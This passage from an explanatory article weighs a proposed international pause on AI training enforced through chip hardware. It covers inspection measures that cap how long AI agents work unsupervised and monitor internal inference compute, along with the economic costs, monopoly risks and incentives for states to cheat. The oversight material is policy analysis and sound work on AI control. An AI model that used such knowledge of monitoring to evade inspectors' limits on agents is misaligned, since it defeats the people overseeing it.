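Untested ideas would also pile up. If the pause ended or a state broke out of it, developers could start testing ten years of agents' proposals as soon as they had chips that can train models. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related point that the more capable models are when a pause begins, the less time a cheat needs to reach a given advance.

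Inspectors could limit the agents directly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes auditing the jobs that use the most compute, capping how long agents may work alone and monitoring how much compute goes to internal inference. These measures would cover much of what the chip still allows, but inspectors would again have to judge individual jobs, which the factory check was supposed to make unnecessary. The scientific preserves would need similar inspections, though at only a few sites. If the preserves published more efficient training methods, anyone with hidden chips could use them, which could undermine the pause.

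### Who would pay, and why states might keep the bargain

The researchers' main response to concerns about cost is that people could keep using AI. In September, before the working paper appeared, analysts made a similar point about pauses in general to the Los Angeles Times for *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). They said existing models would keep serving customers and growth would slow only a little. But Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent that day and Intel's fell 6 percent. Under a hardwired pause, Nvidia would have to stop making the chips it sells for training, though it could make inference-only ones.

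A bank that wants to adapt a model to its own documents would also be worse off, as would a hospital training a system to read scans, because both need chips that can train models even though neither is developing frontier AI. The plan could allow small training runs on preserves, but ordinary businesses would have to apply for time on them.

Eichengreen and colleagues warn that developers with approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Rivals had already made this complaint about a freeze in general. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is six months behind the leaders and says that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze starts would dominate the market. Building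 that model into the chips would make its lead even harder to challenge, because customers would have to buy new hardware to switch.

On enforcement between states, the op-ed relies on repetition. A government that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of the agreement once others find out. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × later loss > immediate gain

Eichengreen and colleagues worry that American and Chinese leaders may be too impatient to give enough weight to the later loss. A deeper difficulty is that the argument needs the other side to be able to retaliate. If a secret training run produced a decisive military advantage, the other side might have no later chance to punish it. The agreement would then depend on finding the run before it finished.

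Fithian and Holliday find the history of nuclear arms control encouraging, but *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, draws the opposite lesson from the Nonproliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have built the bomb since. The article credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. A pause on training chips would have to bind the two largest AI powers, and neither can offer the other such guarantees. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness, which he says could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks disabled critical infrastructure.
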